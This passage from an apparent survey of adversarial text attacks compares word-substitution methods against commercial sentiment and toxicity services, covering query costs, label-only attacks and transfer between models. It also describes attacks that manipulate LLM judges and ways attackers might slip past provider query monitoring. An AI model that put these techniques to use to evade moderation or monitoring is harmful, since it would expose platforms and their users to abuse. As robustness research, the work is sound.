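BAE had the strictest sentence filter but did worst in human evaluation. TextFooler did best on both human measures, and it is the only one of the four attacks that filters by the cosine similarity of word vectors. These results and Morris and colleagues' test of removing each filter suggest that checking individual words protects meaning better than comparing whole sentences with USE.

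The last two columns differ so much because a change in meaning often doesn't affect the label. A review that calls a film "frightening" instead of "gripping" has a different meaning but may still be positive. The share of texts that kept their label did not differ significantly between TextFooler's altered reviews and unaltered ones. Most of TextFooler's successes are therefore real if judged by sentiment labels, but almost none are by Hauser and colleagues' standard.

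Readers also judged 60.3 percent of the altered reviews to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4 percent of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues selected texts evenly across perturbation rates, up to 40 percent for most attacks, so their sample may contain a larger share of heavily edited texts than an attack normally produces.

### When the filter makes the mistake

If an alteration changes a text's meaning but the text still passes the similarity filter, the classifier's new label may be correct. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example, because it fools the similarity model. In the example of the two men, the classifier judged whether the sentence followed from "Two bearded men sit side by side". It correctly changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts", but USE still gave the new sentence a similarity score of 0.93.

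To find out how common this is, Morris attacked the similarity model, replacing at least three words with antonyms while keeping the score above the threshold. Ordinary attacks on the classifier succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attacks at any given threshold. Morris concludes that most adversarial texts probably expose errors in the classifier. The test covers only antonyms, though, so it misses texts whose meaning changes because a replacement word is unrelated or matches the wrong sense of the original.

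Recent work also uses large language models to check meaning. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) used GPT-5 to score how well stylistic edits preserved meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Edits aimed at sentiment scored 0.887 and edits aimed at authority scored 0.717. Both scored lower than changes to a text's structure. A researcher can ask a language model specifically about a negation or a changed fact, which a single cosine similarity score doesn't allow.

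Language models can be fooled too. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested three attacks on four language models that judge the quality of other models' output. On text summarisation, the attacks succeeded 69.6 percent of the time on average. Those attacks were designed to manipulate the judge, unlike changes made to a text to fool a sentiment classifier. The risk is greater if an attack consults the judge during its search, because a search through thousands of versions will tend to find the ones that the judge wrongly accepts. Researchers can reduce this risk by having a different model, or people, check the final texts.

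### What a real attacker needs

The definition of a successful attack has changed little. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which attacks classifiers built on large language models, still requires an adversarial text to preserve the original meaning. Researchers disagree more about whether readers may notice the changes. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) accepts obvious misspellings only when the aim is to make a model more robust, because people and grammar checkers would easily spot them in a practical attack.

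*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that security research should start from what real attackers want. Someone who posts "st.upid" under a news article wants the target to understand the insult, and it does not matter if people notice the dot. In the TextBugger reader study, people labelled altered texts almost as accurately as unaltered ones, even though they spotted many of the edits. Morris and colleagues give the similar example of an illegally shared PDF, whose readers know someone has altered it and do not care. Chen and colleagues built a simple attack for such purposes from hand-written rules and found it more practical than earlier methods.

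Readers will accept abuse and some other messages in a damaged form, so the right test for these is whether people still understand them. An attacker who wants to deceive readers has to meet a higher standard. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a phishing email in awkward English may get past the filter and still fail because it makes the recipient suspicious. Fake reviews and fake news have the same problem, and a plagiarised essay also needs correct grammar.

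To measure a classifier's errors, researchers need to know that the correct label has stayed the same, and the most direct check is to ask people to label the altered text. Similarity of meaning is only a substitute for this check, and it can be wrong in either direction. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. Many changes of meaning leave a review's label the same, but a small one can change the correct answer in a task such as SNLI. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a classifier has to decide what follows from "a kid with red hat is running". "A kid is running" follows but "a girl is running" does not, so the classifier is right to change its answer when "kid" is replaced with "girl".

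## Attacking an online service by querying it

Most of the attacks described so far ran against models on the researchers' own computers, where queries are free. In 2018, Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on ten sentiment classifiers and five toxicity classifiers, most of them commercial online services.

### TextBugger's tests in 2018

The sentiment tests used long film reviews from IMDB and short ones from MR. TextBugger had access to the classifiers' scores and had to keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 between the original and altered text. In every test, the baseline, DeepWordBug, changed 10 percent of the words. The tables give times in seconds per text.

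IMDB:

| Target | Accuracy before attack | DeepWordBug success | DeepWordBug time | TextBugger success | TextBugger time | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 43.6% | 267 | 70.1% | 33 | 1.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 691 | 97.1% | 99 | 8.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 56.3% | 182 | 100.0% | 23 | 5.7% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 75.3% | 68.1% | 44 | 100.0% | 4.6 | 1.2% |
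| Facebook fastText | 86.7% | 67.0% | 0.14 | 85.4% | 0.03 | 5.0% |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 79.6% | 813 | 92.0% | 129 | 2.2% |
| TheySay | 86.0% | 9.5% | 889 | 94.3% | 134 | 4.1% |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 63.8% | 674 | 90.0% | 45 | 1.4% |
| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 57.3% | 303 | 97.2% | 59 | 8.9% |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 31.1% | 586 | 65.7% | 117 | 6.1% |

MR:

| Target | Accuracy before attack | DeepWordBug success | DeepWordBug time | TextBugger success | TextBugger time | Words changed by TextBugger |
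|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 76.7% | 67.3% | 35 | 86.9% | 14 | 3.8% |
| IBM Watson | 84.0% | 70.8% | 150 | 98.8% | 44 | 4.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 67.5% | 71.3% | 44 | 96.8% | 12 | 4.2% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 73.9% | 69.1% | 40 | 95.7% | 3.3 | 4.8% |
| Facebook fastText | 89.5% | 37.0% | 0.02 | 65.5% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| ParallelDots | 54.5% | 76.6% | 151 | 91.7% | 71 | 4.2% |
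| TheySay | 72.3% | 56.3% | 70 | 90.2% | 30 | 3.1% |
| Aylien | 65.3% | 65.2% | 84 | 94.1% | 14 | 3.5% |
| TextProcessing | 77.6% | 38.1% | 59 | 87.0% | 12 | 5.7% |
| Mashape | 72.0% | 73.6% | 114 | 94.8% | 18 | 5.1% |

For fastText, Li and colleagues attacked a ready-trained model that Facebook had published, not an online service. The attack took a fraction of a second, which suggests that most of the time on the other targets was spent waiting for replies.

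TextBugger can have similar success rates against two services but need to change far more words for one than the other. On IMDB, it altered about three words per review to fool Amazon's classifier and about 19 to fool IBM's. It failed more often against Google's, but if the success rate counts only reviews that Google's classifier first labelled correctly, the attack still cut that classifier's accuracy from 85.3 to 25.5 percent.

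Several services did poorly before any attack. ParallelDots labelled only 54.5 percent of the MR reviews correctly, and a program that always answered "positive" would have scored 50 percent. ParallelDots also has a neutral label, which may account for some of its errors.

Li and colleagues do not say how many reviews they sent to each service. At 691 seconds per review, running DeepWordBug against IBM on all 25,000 IMDB test reviews, one after another, would have taken 200 days, so they probably used a sample. The smaller the sample, the less certain the 100 percent results are.

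For toxicity, they used 12,630 toxic and 12,630 harmless Wikipedia comments from a competition on the data science site Kaggle. The comments averaged 55 words.

| Target | Accuracy before attack | DeepWordBug success | DeepWordBug time | TextBugger success | TextBugger time | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 98.7% | 33.5% | 400 | 60.1% | 103 | 5.6% |
| IBM Natural Language Classifier | 85.3% | 9.1% | 75 | 61.8% | 22 | 7.0% |
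| Facebook fastText | 84.3% | 31.8% | 0.05 | 58.2% | 0.03 | 5.7% |
| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 79.3% | 149 | 82.1% | 23 | 4.0% |
| Aylien | 74.5% | 53.1% | 229 | 68.4% | 37 | 32.0% |

Li and colleagues trained the IBM and fastText classifiers themselves, on 80 percent of the comments, because neither product came with a toxicity model. Those two rows therefore show results for models that no website was using. The Aylien row is a poor comparison between the attacks because TextBugger changed more than three times as many words there as DeepWordBug.

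Perspective was by far the most accurate target, but the competition carried Jigsaw's name, so Jigsaw may have trained Perspective on some of the same comments. Li and colleagues also treated a toxicity score of 22 percent as "78 percent non-toxic", which implies a threshold of 50 percent. A site with the common threshold of 70 percent would have been easier to evade.

They reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in the next version.

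### Which of the services still run

Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026 because, it says, better AI has reduced demand for a standalone tool. It names no successor but mentions that other tools inspired by Perspective are available.

Amazon Comprehend is still running, but AWS announced in *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* (2026) that three of its features would close to new customers on 30 April 2026: topic modelling, event detection and a check for unsafe prompts. AWS said the other features, including sentiment analysis, are unaffected. For topics and events, it directs customers to large language models on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting them.

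Microsoft now lists its sentiment service as a legacy capability and will retire it on 31 March 2029. Microsoft advises customers to start new projects with the models on its Foundry platform. Google Cloud still lists a price for sentiment requests.

Like Perspective, the other services may have changed their models since 2018, but anyone with a copy of the published fastText model can rerun the test on the same classifier.

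### What one attack costs

Li and colleagues give times but no query counts, so estimating the cost requires counts from other attacks. Maheshwary and colleagues measured several of these counts on IMDB reviews with BERT as the target. If a word and the space after it average six characters, a 215-word review has about 1,290 characters. AWS charges $0.0001 per 100 characters, or $0.0013 per query. The times are based on Amazon's limit of 20 queries per second.

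| Attack | Queries per review | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1,130 | $1.47 | 57 seconds |
| PWWS | 1,584 | $2.06 | 79 seconds |
| Genetic algorithm | 7,945 | $10.33 | 7 minutes |
| Particle swarm | 81,351 | $105.76 | 68 minutes |

These averages cover only successful attacks, but failed attacks cost money too, and the genetic algorithm failed on about a third of the reviews. The cost also depends on the target. Against an LSTM, TextFooler needed only 544 queries, or $0.71.

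A 20-word review is much cheaper to attack. Amazon bills each query at the 300-character minimum, so the 166 queries that TextFooler needed against BERT on MR would cost five cents. For its first 12 months, an account also gets 50,000 free 100-character units a month, enough for three TextFooler attacks on long reviews.

### When only a label comes back

Because small edits to the original text rarely change the label, most label-only attacks start from the other side:

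1. Replace words at random with synonyms until the label changes. The text now fools the target but may read badly.
2. Put the original words back one at a time. Keep each restoration if the label is still wrong, and undo it if the label becomes correct.
3. Try to replace the remaining substitutes with words closer in meaning, again keeping only versions that fool the target.

A single label is now informative because it shows whether the attack needs a particular change. In an invented example, the attacker starts with the review "Slow plot but truly wonderful acting", confirms that the classifier labels it positive, and then continues as follows.

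| Text sent | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sluggish storyline but genuinely wondrous performing | Negative | Starting point |
| Sluggish storyline but genuinely wondrous acting | Negative | Keep "acting" |
| Sluggish plot but genuinely wondrous acting | Negative | Keep "plot" |
| Slow plot but genuinely wondrous acting | Negative | Keep "Slow" |
| Slow plot but truly wondrous acting | Positive | Return to "genuinely" |
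| Slow plot but genuinely wonderful acting | Positive | Return to "wondrous" |

The attacker finds the same text that TextFooler found using scores, but with seven queries instead of 13. The attacker was lucky that the first random version fooled the classifier.

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) introduced this starting procedure for text and used a genetic algorithm to improve the result. Later methods use the labels to estimate which direction to move in the space of word vectors.

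It is less clear how often attackers see only labels. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBA* that label-only attacks are more practical because most real services withhold their scores. But all five moderation services in the 2025 audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues returned scores, so label-only access is more typical of someone posting on a moderated website.

### Attacks with small query budgets

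Three methods published in 2026 try to make label-only attacks work with between 50 and 1,000 queries per text.

LBA starts from a heavily changed text, like the earlier methods. It then repeatedly picks one of the changed words at random and proposes another synonym for it. Before spending a query, it calculates an acceptance rate on the attacker's own computer:

α = min(1, [π(new) · g(current | new)] / [π(current) · g(new | current)])

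The function π estimates how promising a text is by multiplying a quality score by a measure of how often changes at that position have fooled the target so far. The quality score combines the share of changed words, similarity to the original, grammar and fluency. The function g adjusts for how similar the two versions are to the original. LBA sends the new text to the target only if α exceeds a random number, so it rejects many poor candidates without a query but occasionally tries an unlikely one. It can return to any changed word, so it can revise early choices.

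Guo and colleagues counted every query towards the budget, including those used to find the starting text. The table gives the smallest and largest budgets they used against BERT.

| Dataset | Queries allowed | LBA success | Words changed by LBA | TextFooler success, using scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 73.2% |
| AG news | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 16.1% |
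| AG news | 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 55.9% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 32.2% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6% | 80.1% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 40.3% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% | 75.0% |

LBA succeeds more often than TextFooler, even though it has less information, because its random start changes many words at once. TextFooler spends its first queries ranking the words and then changes them one at a time, so it often runs out of queries before the label changes. All the label-only attacks in the comparison had the same success rates because they used the same starting texts, but LBA's final texts were closer to the originals. With 400 queries on IMDB, LBA changed 4.2 percent of words, while the next best label-only attack changed 14.1 percent.

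Some of the successful attacks on short reviews probably changed the reviews' meaning. Ten volunteers labelled 50 of LBA's altered texts from each of two datasets. Their labels matched the original ones for 90.6 percent of the texts from IMDB but only 70.4 percent of those from MR, which has shorter reviews. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers' labels matched on unaltered reviews.

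They also attacked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the only commercially hosted model in the tests of these three methods. LBA succeeded on 71.7 percent of MR reviews with 50 queries and on 50.7 percent of Yelp reviews with 200, changing about a fifth of the words on both datasets.

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, start from the original text instead. Their method looks for a small set of words S that holds the label in place even when other words change:

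p(S) = probability that F(z) = F(x), over altered texts z that keep every word in S

The attack starts with an empty set of words, S, and adds one word at a time. To estimate p(S), the probability that the label stays the same when random words outside S are hidden, it hides such words repeatedly and counts how often the label is unchanged. At each step, a statistical procedure uses more queries on the candidate words that are hardest to tell apart. Once p(S) very probably exceeds a chosen threshold, the attack replaces the words in S with near-synonyms. It gives up early on texts whose labels hardly ever change, which saves queries for easier texts.

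Testing sets of words helps when the meaning depends on a combination of words. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", the method picks out "hard" and "resist", which express praise only as a pair.

With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack fooled BERT on 47.5 percent of MR reviews, 39.7 percent of Yahoo texts, 15.5 percent of Amazon reviews and 9.7 percent of Yelp reviews. On Yelp it only tied with the best earlier method, though it changed half as many words.

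These rates are not directly comparable with LBA's, which look far better, because the two studies set different limits on editing. Both tested an earlier attack, LeapAttack, against BERT on the MR dataset with 100 queries. It succeeded on 93.6 percent of texts in Guo and colleagues' study, where it changed 17.0 percent of words, and on 37.6 percent in Liang and colleagues' study, where it changed 5.0 percent. A success rate for a given query budget therefore means little without the limit on changed words.

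*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) runs three existing attacks in sequence, because different attacks succeed on different texts. Each attack passes its unused queries to the next. OASIS chooses the sequence without querying the target, by testing candidates on a local BERT model with 100 MR reviews and looking for a good balance between success and the number of changed words. It chose HQA-Attack, which refines a heavily changed text, then VIWHard, which uses a local model to find important words, then TextHacker, which learns from the edits that have changed the label so far.

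OASIS adds two more attacks to HQA-Attack. It allowed 1,000 queries in total, changes to at most 10 percent of words and a minimum similarity of 0.9. Against DistilBERT, adding the two attacks raised the success rate by between one and six percentage points, from 73.9 to 75.1 percent on Yelp reviews, 55.6 to 61.2 percent on Yahoo texts, 43.8 to 44.8 percent on short film reviews and 32.5 to 36.8 percent on news stories.

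In the paper's tests against a version of the language model Qwen2.5 trained for the task, HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8 percent of Yahoo texts, but a different sequence that also begins with HQA-Attack succeeded on 49.5 percent. This is hard to explain, because the first attack in a sequence has the whole budget available, so adding others after it should not lower the rate. The quality limits were also loose enough to accept a review that begins "coldly are now two signs".

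### Query limits and monitoring

Quotas mostly affect attackers who use inefficient searches. At Perspective's standard rate of one query per second, TextFooler's 1,130 queries take 19 minutes, while a 100-query attack takes less than two. Maheshwary and colleagues tested attacks on 500 IMDB reviews with a limit of 1,000 queries per review. Their own attack produced at least 200 more adversarial texts than the best older method.

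An attacker who tests texts by posting them on a website is limited to fewer queries, because each one is a comment that a moderator may see. Even a 50-query attack means posting 50 versions of the same insult. An attacker with an account at the company that provides the site's classifier can avoid this by querying the classifier directly.

A provider could look for the same pattern. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that sending large numbers of similar texts increases an attacker's risk of exposure. One way to find such texts is the hashing technique that Maheshwary and colleagues use to save queries. It turns each text into a vector u, draws random vectors r and records one bit for each:

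h(u) = 1 if r · u ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Similar texts tend to get the same hash, which is a string of bits. The attacker groups candidate texts by hash and sends only one from each group. A provider could store the hashes of each account's recent queries and raise an alarm when too many match.

If θ is the angle between two vectors, they get the same bit with probability P = 1 − θ/π. With d bits per hash and L independent sets of random vectors, the chance that at least one hash matches completely is

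1 − (1 − P^d)^L

For two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.95, P is about 0.90. With 20 bits and 15 sets, a provider would match them 85 percent of the time. Two texts whose vectors are at right angles would match about once in 70,000 comparisons. Real reviews of similar films would match more often because their vectors are closer together.

False alarms are a bigger problem because honest customers also send near-duplicates. A forum may receive many copies of the same spam message, and a website may rescore a comment each time its writer edits it. An attacker can also spread queries across several accounts or mix them with unrelated text.

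There is little public evidence that providers use such detection. For TextBugger, Li and colleagues sent many slightly different versions of the same texts to commercial services in 2018. They mention call limits and costs as obstacles but do not report that any service blocked them. No provider stopped the 2025 audit. But neither study set out to test for monitoring, and a provider could flag an account without blocking it.

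## How often texts made on a local model fool another model

On a local model, an attacker can test as many edits as the computer can handle, without fees, quotas, or queries that a provider might notice. The attacker can then send the resulting text to the target unchanged, or use the local model only to rank the words and test substitutes on the target.

### Carrying over only the ranking

If the attacker uses the local model's word ranking, they don't need to query the target to score each word. For a 20-word sentence with five possible replacements per word, this lowers the maximum from 121 queries to 101. Mistakes in the ranking do limited harm because the target's scores still show which replacements work.

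*Explain2Attack* (2020) learns to rank words by importance using a substitute model trained on texts from a different domain, because an attacker may not have data like the target's. Hossam and colleagues' follow-up trains the substitute on the target's predictions instead, which requires some extra queries beforehand. Maheshwary and colleagues run the text once through a pretrained attention model to score all the words together.

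An attacker can also learn from earlier attacks on the same target. The method in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) starts with ordinary deletion scores. After collecting enough queries and outcomes, it trains a small model on them to predict which words are worth changing.

If the attacker keeps querying the target, the choice of local model may hardly matter. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) describes an attack on detectors of AI-written text. The attack uses a local model in training but still queries the target. With three combinations of local model and training data, it succeeded on 95.7 to 96.6 percent of texts, using 63 to 66 queries per text. The choice of local model matters much more when the attacker sends only a finished text.

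### TextBugger's texts on commercial services

In 2018, Li and colleagues ran TextBugger with white-box access on three local models: logistic regression (a simple linear classifier), a CNN and an LSTM. They then tried the altered texts on the services they had also attacked directly. In the table, "errors" is the share of unaltered texts that the target misclassified, and the last column repeats the success rates of the direct attacks from the previous section.

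| Dataset | Target | Errors | Made on logistic regression | Made on CNN | Made on LSTM | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | IBM Watson | 10.4% | 14.5% | 21.2% | 27.3% | 97.1% |
| IMDB | Microsoft Azure | 10.4% | 24.8% | 31.4% | 26.7% | 100.0% |
| IMDB | Google Cloud NLP | 14.7% | 15.1% | 20.4% | 27.4% | 70.1% |
| IMDB | fastText | 13.3% | 18.8% | 25.3% | 23.1% | 85.4% |
| IMDB | Amazon Comprehend | 24.7% | 19.0% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 100.0% |
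| MR | IBM Watson | 16.0% | 22.4% | 25.3% | 21.9% | 98.8% |
| MR | Microsoft Azure | 32.5% | 39.5% | 28.2% | 17.7% | 96.8% |
| MR | Google Cloud NLP | 23.3% | 31.3% | 21.0% | 22.5% | 86.9% |
| MR | fastText | 10.5% | 19.8% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 65.5% |
| MR | Amazon Comprehend | 26.1% | 29.8% | 20.5% | 18.7% | 95.7% |
| Toxic comments | Perspective | 1.3% | 38.1% | 26.4% | 23.1% | 60.1% |
| Toxic comments | IBM classifier | 14.7% | 32.2% | 27.1% | 26.5% | 61.8% |
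| Toxic comments | fastText | 15.7% | 29.0% | 25.7% | 25.9% | 58.2% |
| Toxic comments | ParallelDots | 27.6% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 28.1% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Aylien | 25.5% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 31.4% | 68.4% |

On average, texts made on a local model fooled these targets 23 percent of the time on IMDB, 24 percent on MR and 35 percent on toxic comments. Attacks that queried the target directly succeeded far more often. On IMDB, TextBugger's direct attack fooled Amazon's service every time, but texts made on a local model fooled it at most a quarter of the time. The gap was smaller for Perspective, where texts from the best local model succeeded 38.1 percent of the time and the direct attack 60.1 percent.

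An attack stops editing a text as soon as the local model's label changes, so many of its texts only just fool that model and may not fool another. In the invented review, "Slow plot but genuinely wondrous acting" received a confidence of 0.47 for positive. A second classifier that gave it 0.52 would nearly agree with the first but would still label it correctly.

Some of the apparent transfer may be errors that the services would have made anyway. For example, Amazon's error rate on unaltered IMDB reviews was about the same as the share of transferred texts that "fooled" it. Li and colleagues do not say whether they excluded reviews that a service already got wrong. Eight of the 45 transfer figures are lower than the target's error rate on unaltered texts, which suggests that they excluded such reviews or used reviews that were easier than average. The results for Perspective are the most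 convincing, because it misclassified only 1.3 percent of unaltered comments. The high figures for ParallelDots and Aylien are weaker evidence, because both services misclassified more than a quarter of unaltered comments.

The best local model depended on the dataset. Averaged over the five targets, texts made on logistic regression fooled the targets more often than texts from other local models on toxic comments (40.7 percent) and MR (28.6 percent). On IMDB they did worst (18.4 percent), and texts made on the LSTM did best (25.9 percent). An attacker who cannot query the target has no direct way to find out which local model will work best. Still, these results show that a simple one can be enough. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar result for records of network traffic, where examples made on logistic regression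 fooled language models about as often as those made on a more complex classifier (50.5 and 50.1 percent).

Small differences in the table deserve little weight because some of the published figures are odd. In the IMDB table, the local LSTM and IBM Watson are in adjacent columns and have the same figures for texts made on logistic regression (14.5 percent) and for texts made on the CNN (21.2 percent). Two coincidences are unlikely, so one column probably contains values copied from the other, though it is unclear from the paper which. Two of the paper's tables also give different white-box success rates on MR: 85.1 and 82.1 percent for the CNN, and 80.2 and 88.2 percent for the LSTM.

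The denominator of the transfer rates is also uncertain. The transfer tables list success rates of 82.1 to 95.2 percent for texts tested on the same local model they were made on. If the tables covered only texts that had fooled that model, these rates would all be 100 percent. The tables may therefore include failed attacks, in which case the transfer rate as defined earlier would be slightly higher than the listed one. For texts made on the LSTM and sent to Amazon, it could rise from 25.1 to about 29 percent.

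### TextFooler's texts, and whether BERT is the best source

Jin and colleagues collected texts on which TextFooler had fooled one model and measured how accurately two other models classified them. High accuracy means that few of the texts fooled the other model. InferSent and ESIM are older networks for judging pairs of sentences.

| Dataset | Target | Accuracy on unaltered texts | On texts made on BERT | On texts made on another model |
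|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 89.2% | 84.1% | 74.9% (LSTM) |
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 85.1% | 84.9% (CNN) |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | – | 90.2% (CNN), 87.9% (LSTM) |
| SNLI | InferSent | 84.3% | 58.2% | 49.4% (ESIM) |
| SNLI | ESIM | 86.5% | 54.6% | 62.7% (InferSent) |
| SNLI | BERT | 89.4% | – | 67.7% (InferSent), 59.3% (ESIM) |

BERT correctly classified 90.2 percent of the IMDB reviews altered to fool the word-level CNN, almost the same as its 90.9 percent on unaltered reviews. When TextFooler attacked BERT directly, it cut BERT's accuracy to 13.6 percent.

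Jin and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that texts made on the most accurate model, BERT, transfer best. In the four cases where BERT and another model can be compared as sources for the same target, BERT did better only once, against ESIM. Its texts also transferred less well on average. On IMDB, texts made on the LSTM left the other models with an average accuracy of 81.4 percent, compared with 84.6 percent for texts made on BERT. On SNLI, the averages were 54.4 percent for texts made on ESIM and 56.4 percent for texts made on BERT. These averages are biased in BERT's favour, because only the other models' texts had to fool BERT, the hardest target.

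Transfer was much higher on SNLI than on IMDB, but some of the SNLI transfers may not be model errors. If an edit such as "kid" to "girl" changes the correct answer, two models that both change their answer are right, but the table counts this as a successful transfer.

### What makes two models alike

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, tested transfer between 63 models to find out which model features affect it most. Sixty were CNNs, LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs (which read a text in both directions) of various depths. These models took words, characters or both as input, and the word-level ones started with random vectors or one of three ready-made sets of vectors. The other three models were BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT.

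The experiment had four steps:

1. Attack each model on 1,000 texts, using PWWS or a genetic algorithm, with synonyms from WordNet.
2. Choose 500 texts at random from those that fooled the model.
3. Give these 500 texts to another model and record the share that it misclassifies.
4. Compare pairs of models that differ in only one factor, such as two LSTMs of the same depth with different word vectors.

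Some models are easy to fool whatever the source, so Yuan and colleagues also measured a base rate for each target. They trained the same design again from different random starting values and tested how often texts made on one copy fooled the other. If r(s → t) is the share of texts made on source s that fool target t, and t' is the retrained copy of t, the gap is

gap(s, t) = r(t' → t) − r(s → t)

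In their example, texts made on model C fool model A 70 percent of the time, against a base rate of 90 percent, and model B 50 percent of the time, against a base rate of 60 percent. The shortfall is 20 percentage points for A but only 10 for B, so C is a better stand-in for B even though its texts fool A more often.

The next table gives the average gap in percentage points when the source and target differ in one factor.

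| Factor that differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic | MR, PWWS | MR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The factors rank in the same order in all four columns, with tokenisation mattering most and size least. An attacker therefore gains more by matching how the target splits text than by matching its depth. But the gaps are large only for PWWS. With the genetic algorithm they are all below five points, so the choice of local model made little difference.

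Transfer can also be much easier in one direction than in the other. The following rates are for PWWS on AG News, averaged over all models of each type. "BERT family" covers BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

| Texts made on | LSTM fooled | Bidirectional LSTM fooled | CNN fooled | BERT family fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
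| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Texts made on LSTMs fooled the BERT family 19.0 percent of the time, while texts made on the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7 percent of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT models rely on more words, whereas the older networks often depend on a few keywords. Changing those keywords is enough to fool an LSTM, but BERT can still use the other words. An attack on BERT probably has to change more words, which may include the ones an LSTM depends on.

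Yuan and colleagues write that texts made on BERT models transfer slightly worse than others, the opposite of Jin and colleagues' claim. But in Yuan's table, when the target was any of the three older model types, BERT was the second best of the three sources that differed in type from the target.

Texts made on the BERT family did better against models that do not rely on whole words alone. They fooled character-level models 32.8 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent for texts made on word-level models. Among texts made on other kinds of model, they were also the most successful against models using ELMo, which combines word and character information. BERT models were hard to fool with texts made on other kinds of model. Texts made on word-level models fooled them 16.5 to 17.4 percent of the time, and texts made on character-level models did so 18.6 percent of the time.

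Texts made on one BERT-family model fooled another 39.6 percent of the time, about twice the rate for texts made on any of the older networks. These results suggest that the word-level local models in the 2018 TextBugger tests would be a poor match for some later services, such as Amazon's BERT-based moderation service and Perspective's byte-level model.

### Why texts transfer at all

The same edit can fool two models that were trained separately and have different parameters. The main explanation is that models trained on similar data learn the same accidental associations between words and labels. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of "Spielberg", which tends to appear in positive film reviews although the name expresses no opinion. Any classifier trained on those reviews can learn the association, whatever its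 design.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word w is associated with a label z. Yuan and colleagues define it as

PMI(w, z) = p(w, z) / [p(w) · p(z)]

Here p(w, z) is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and p(w) and p(z) are their separate probabilities. The usual definition takes the logarithm of this ratio. A ratio of 1 means no association. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and a word appears in ten reviews, eight of them positive. Its ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for positive and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for negative.

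Yuan and colleagues found that the synonyms that fooled their models on MR often had very different associations from the words they replaced. In negative reviews, replacing "toilet" with "bathroom" pushes models towards a positive label. In the training data, "toilet" was associated only with negative reviews and "bathroom" only with positive ones. Neither word expresses an opinion about a film, so this must be an accident of which reviews contained them. Other replacements do change the tone. "Mediocre" is more negative than "average", so a model that reacts to this change is partly right.

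Only the direction of these changes is informative. The published values go up to 6.478, but the ratio cannot exceed 2 when two labels are equally common, as in MR, and its logarithm is even smaller.

If shared associations cause transfer, an attacker should be able to fool models using word counts alone. Yuan and colleagues tested this by scoring every possible replacement of w with a synonym v in a text whose correct label is z:

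h(z, w → v) = [PMI(w, z) − PMI(v, z)] + sum over other labels z' of [PMI(v, z') − PMI(w, z')]

A replacement scored high if it weakened the link to the correct label and strengthened the links to the other labels. They applied the highest-scoring replacements first and changed up to 30 percent of the words, without querying any classifier.

| Target | Success on AG News | Success on MR |
|---|---|---|
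| All 63 models | 39.6% | 79.0% |
| LSTM | 45.1% | 87.3% |
| CNN | 39.7% | 84.3% |
| BERT | 19.7% | 45.1% |

This is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because the edits were based only on the training data's statistics. Rules that also used the predictions of several local models did better, so the counts do not explain everything. The comparison also lacks a control in which the attacker replaces the same number of words with random synonyms, so some of the texts may have fooled models only because so many of their words had changed.

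The lower success on AG News is consistent with the explanation. MR contains fewer than 11,000 short texts, so a rare word can easily appear under only one label by chance, while AG News has 120,000 training stories. But AG News's four labels and longer texts could also contribute to the difference. BERT was the hardest of the three single models to fool, perhaps because it had already learned about words from a lot of other text.

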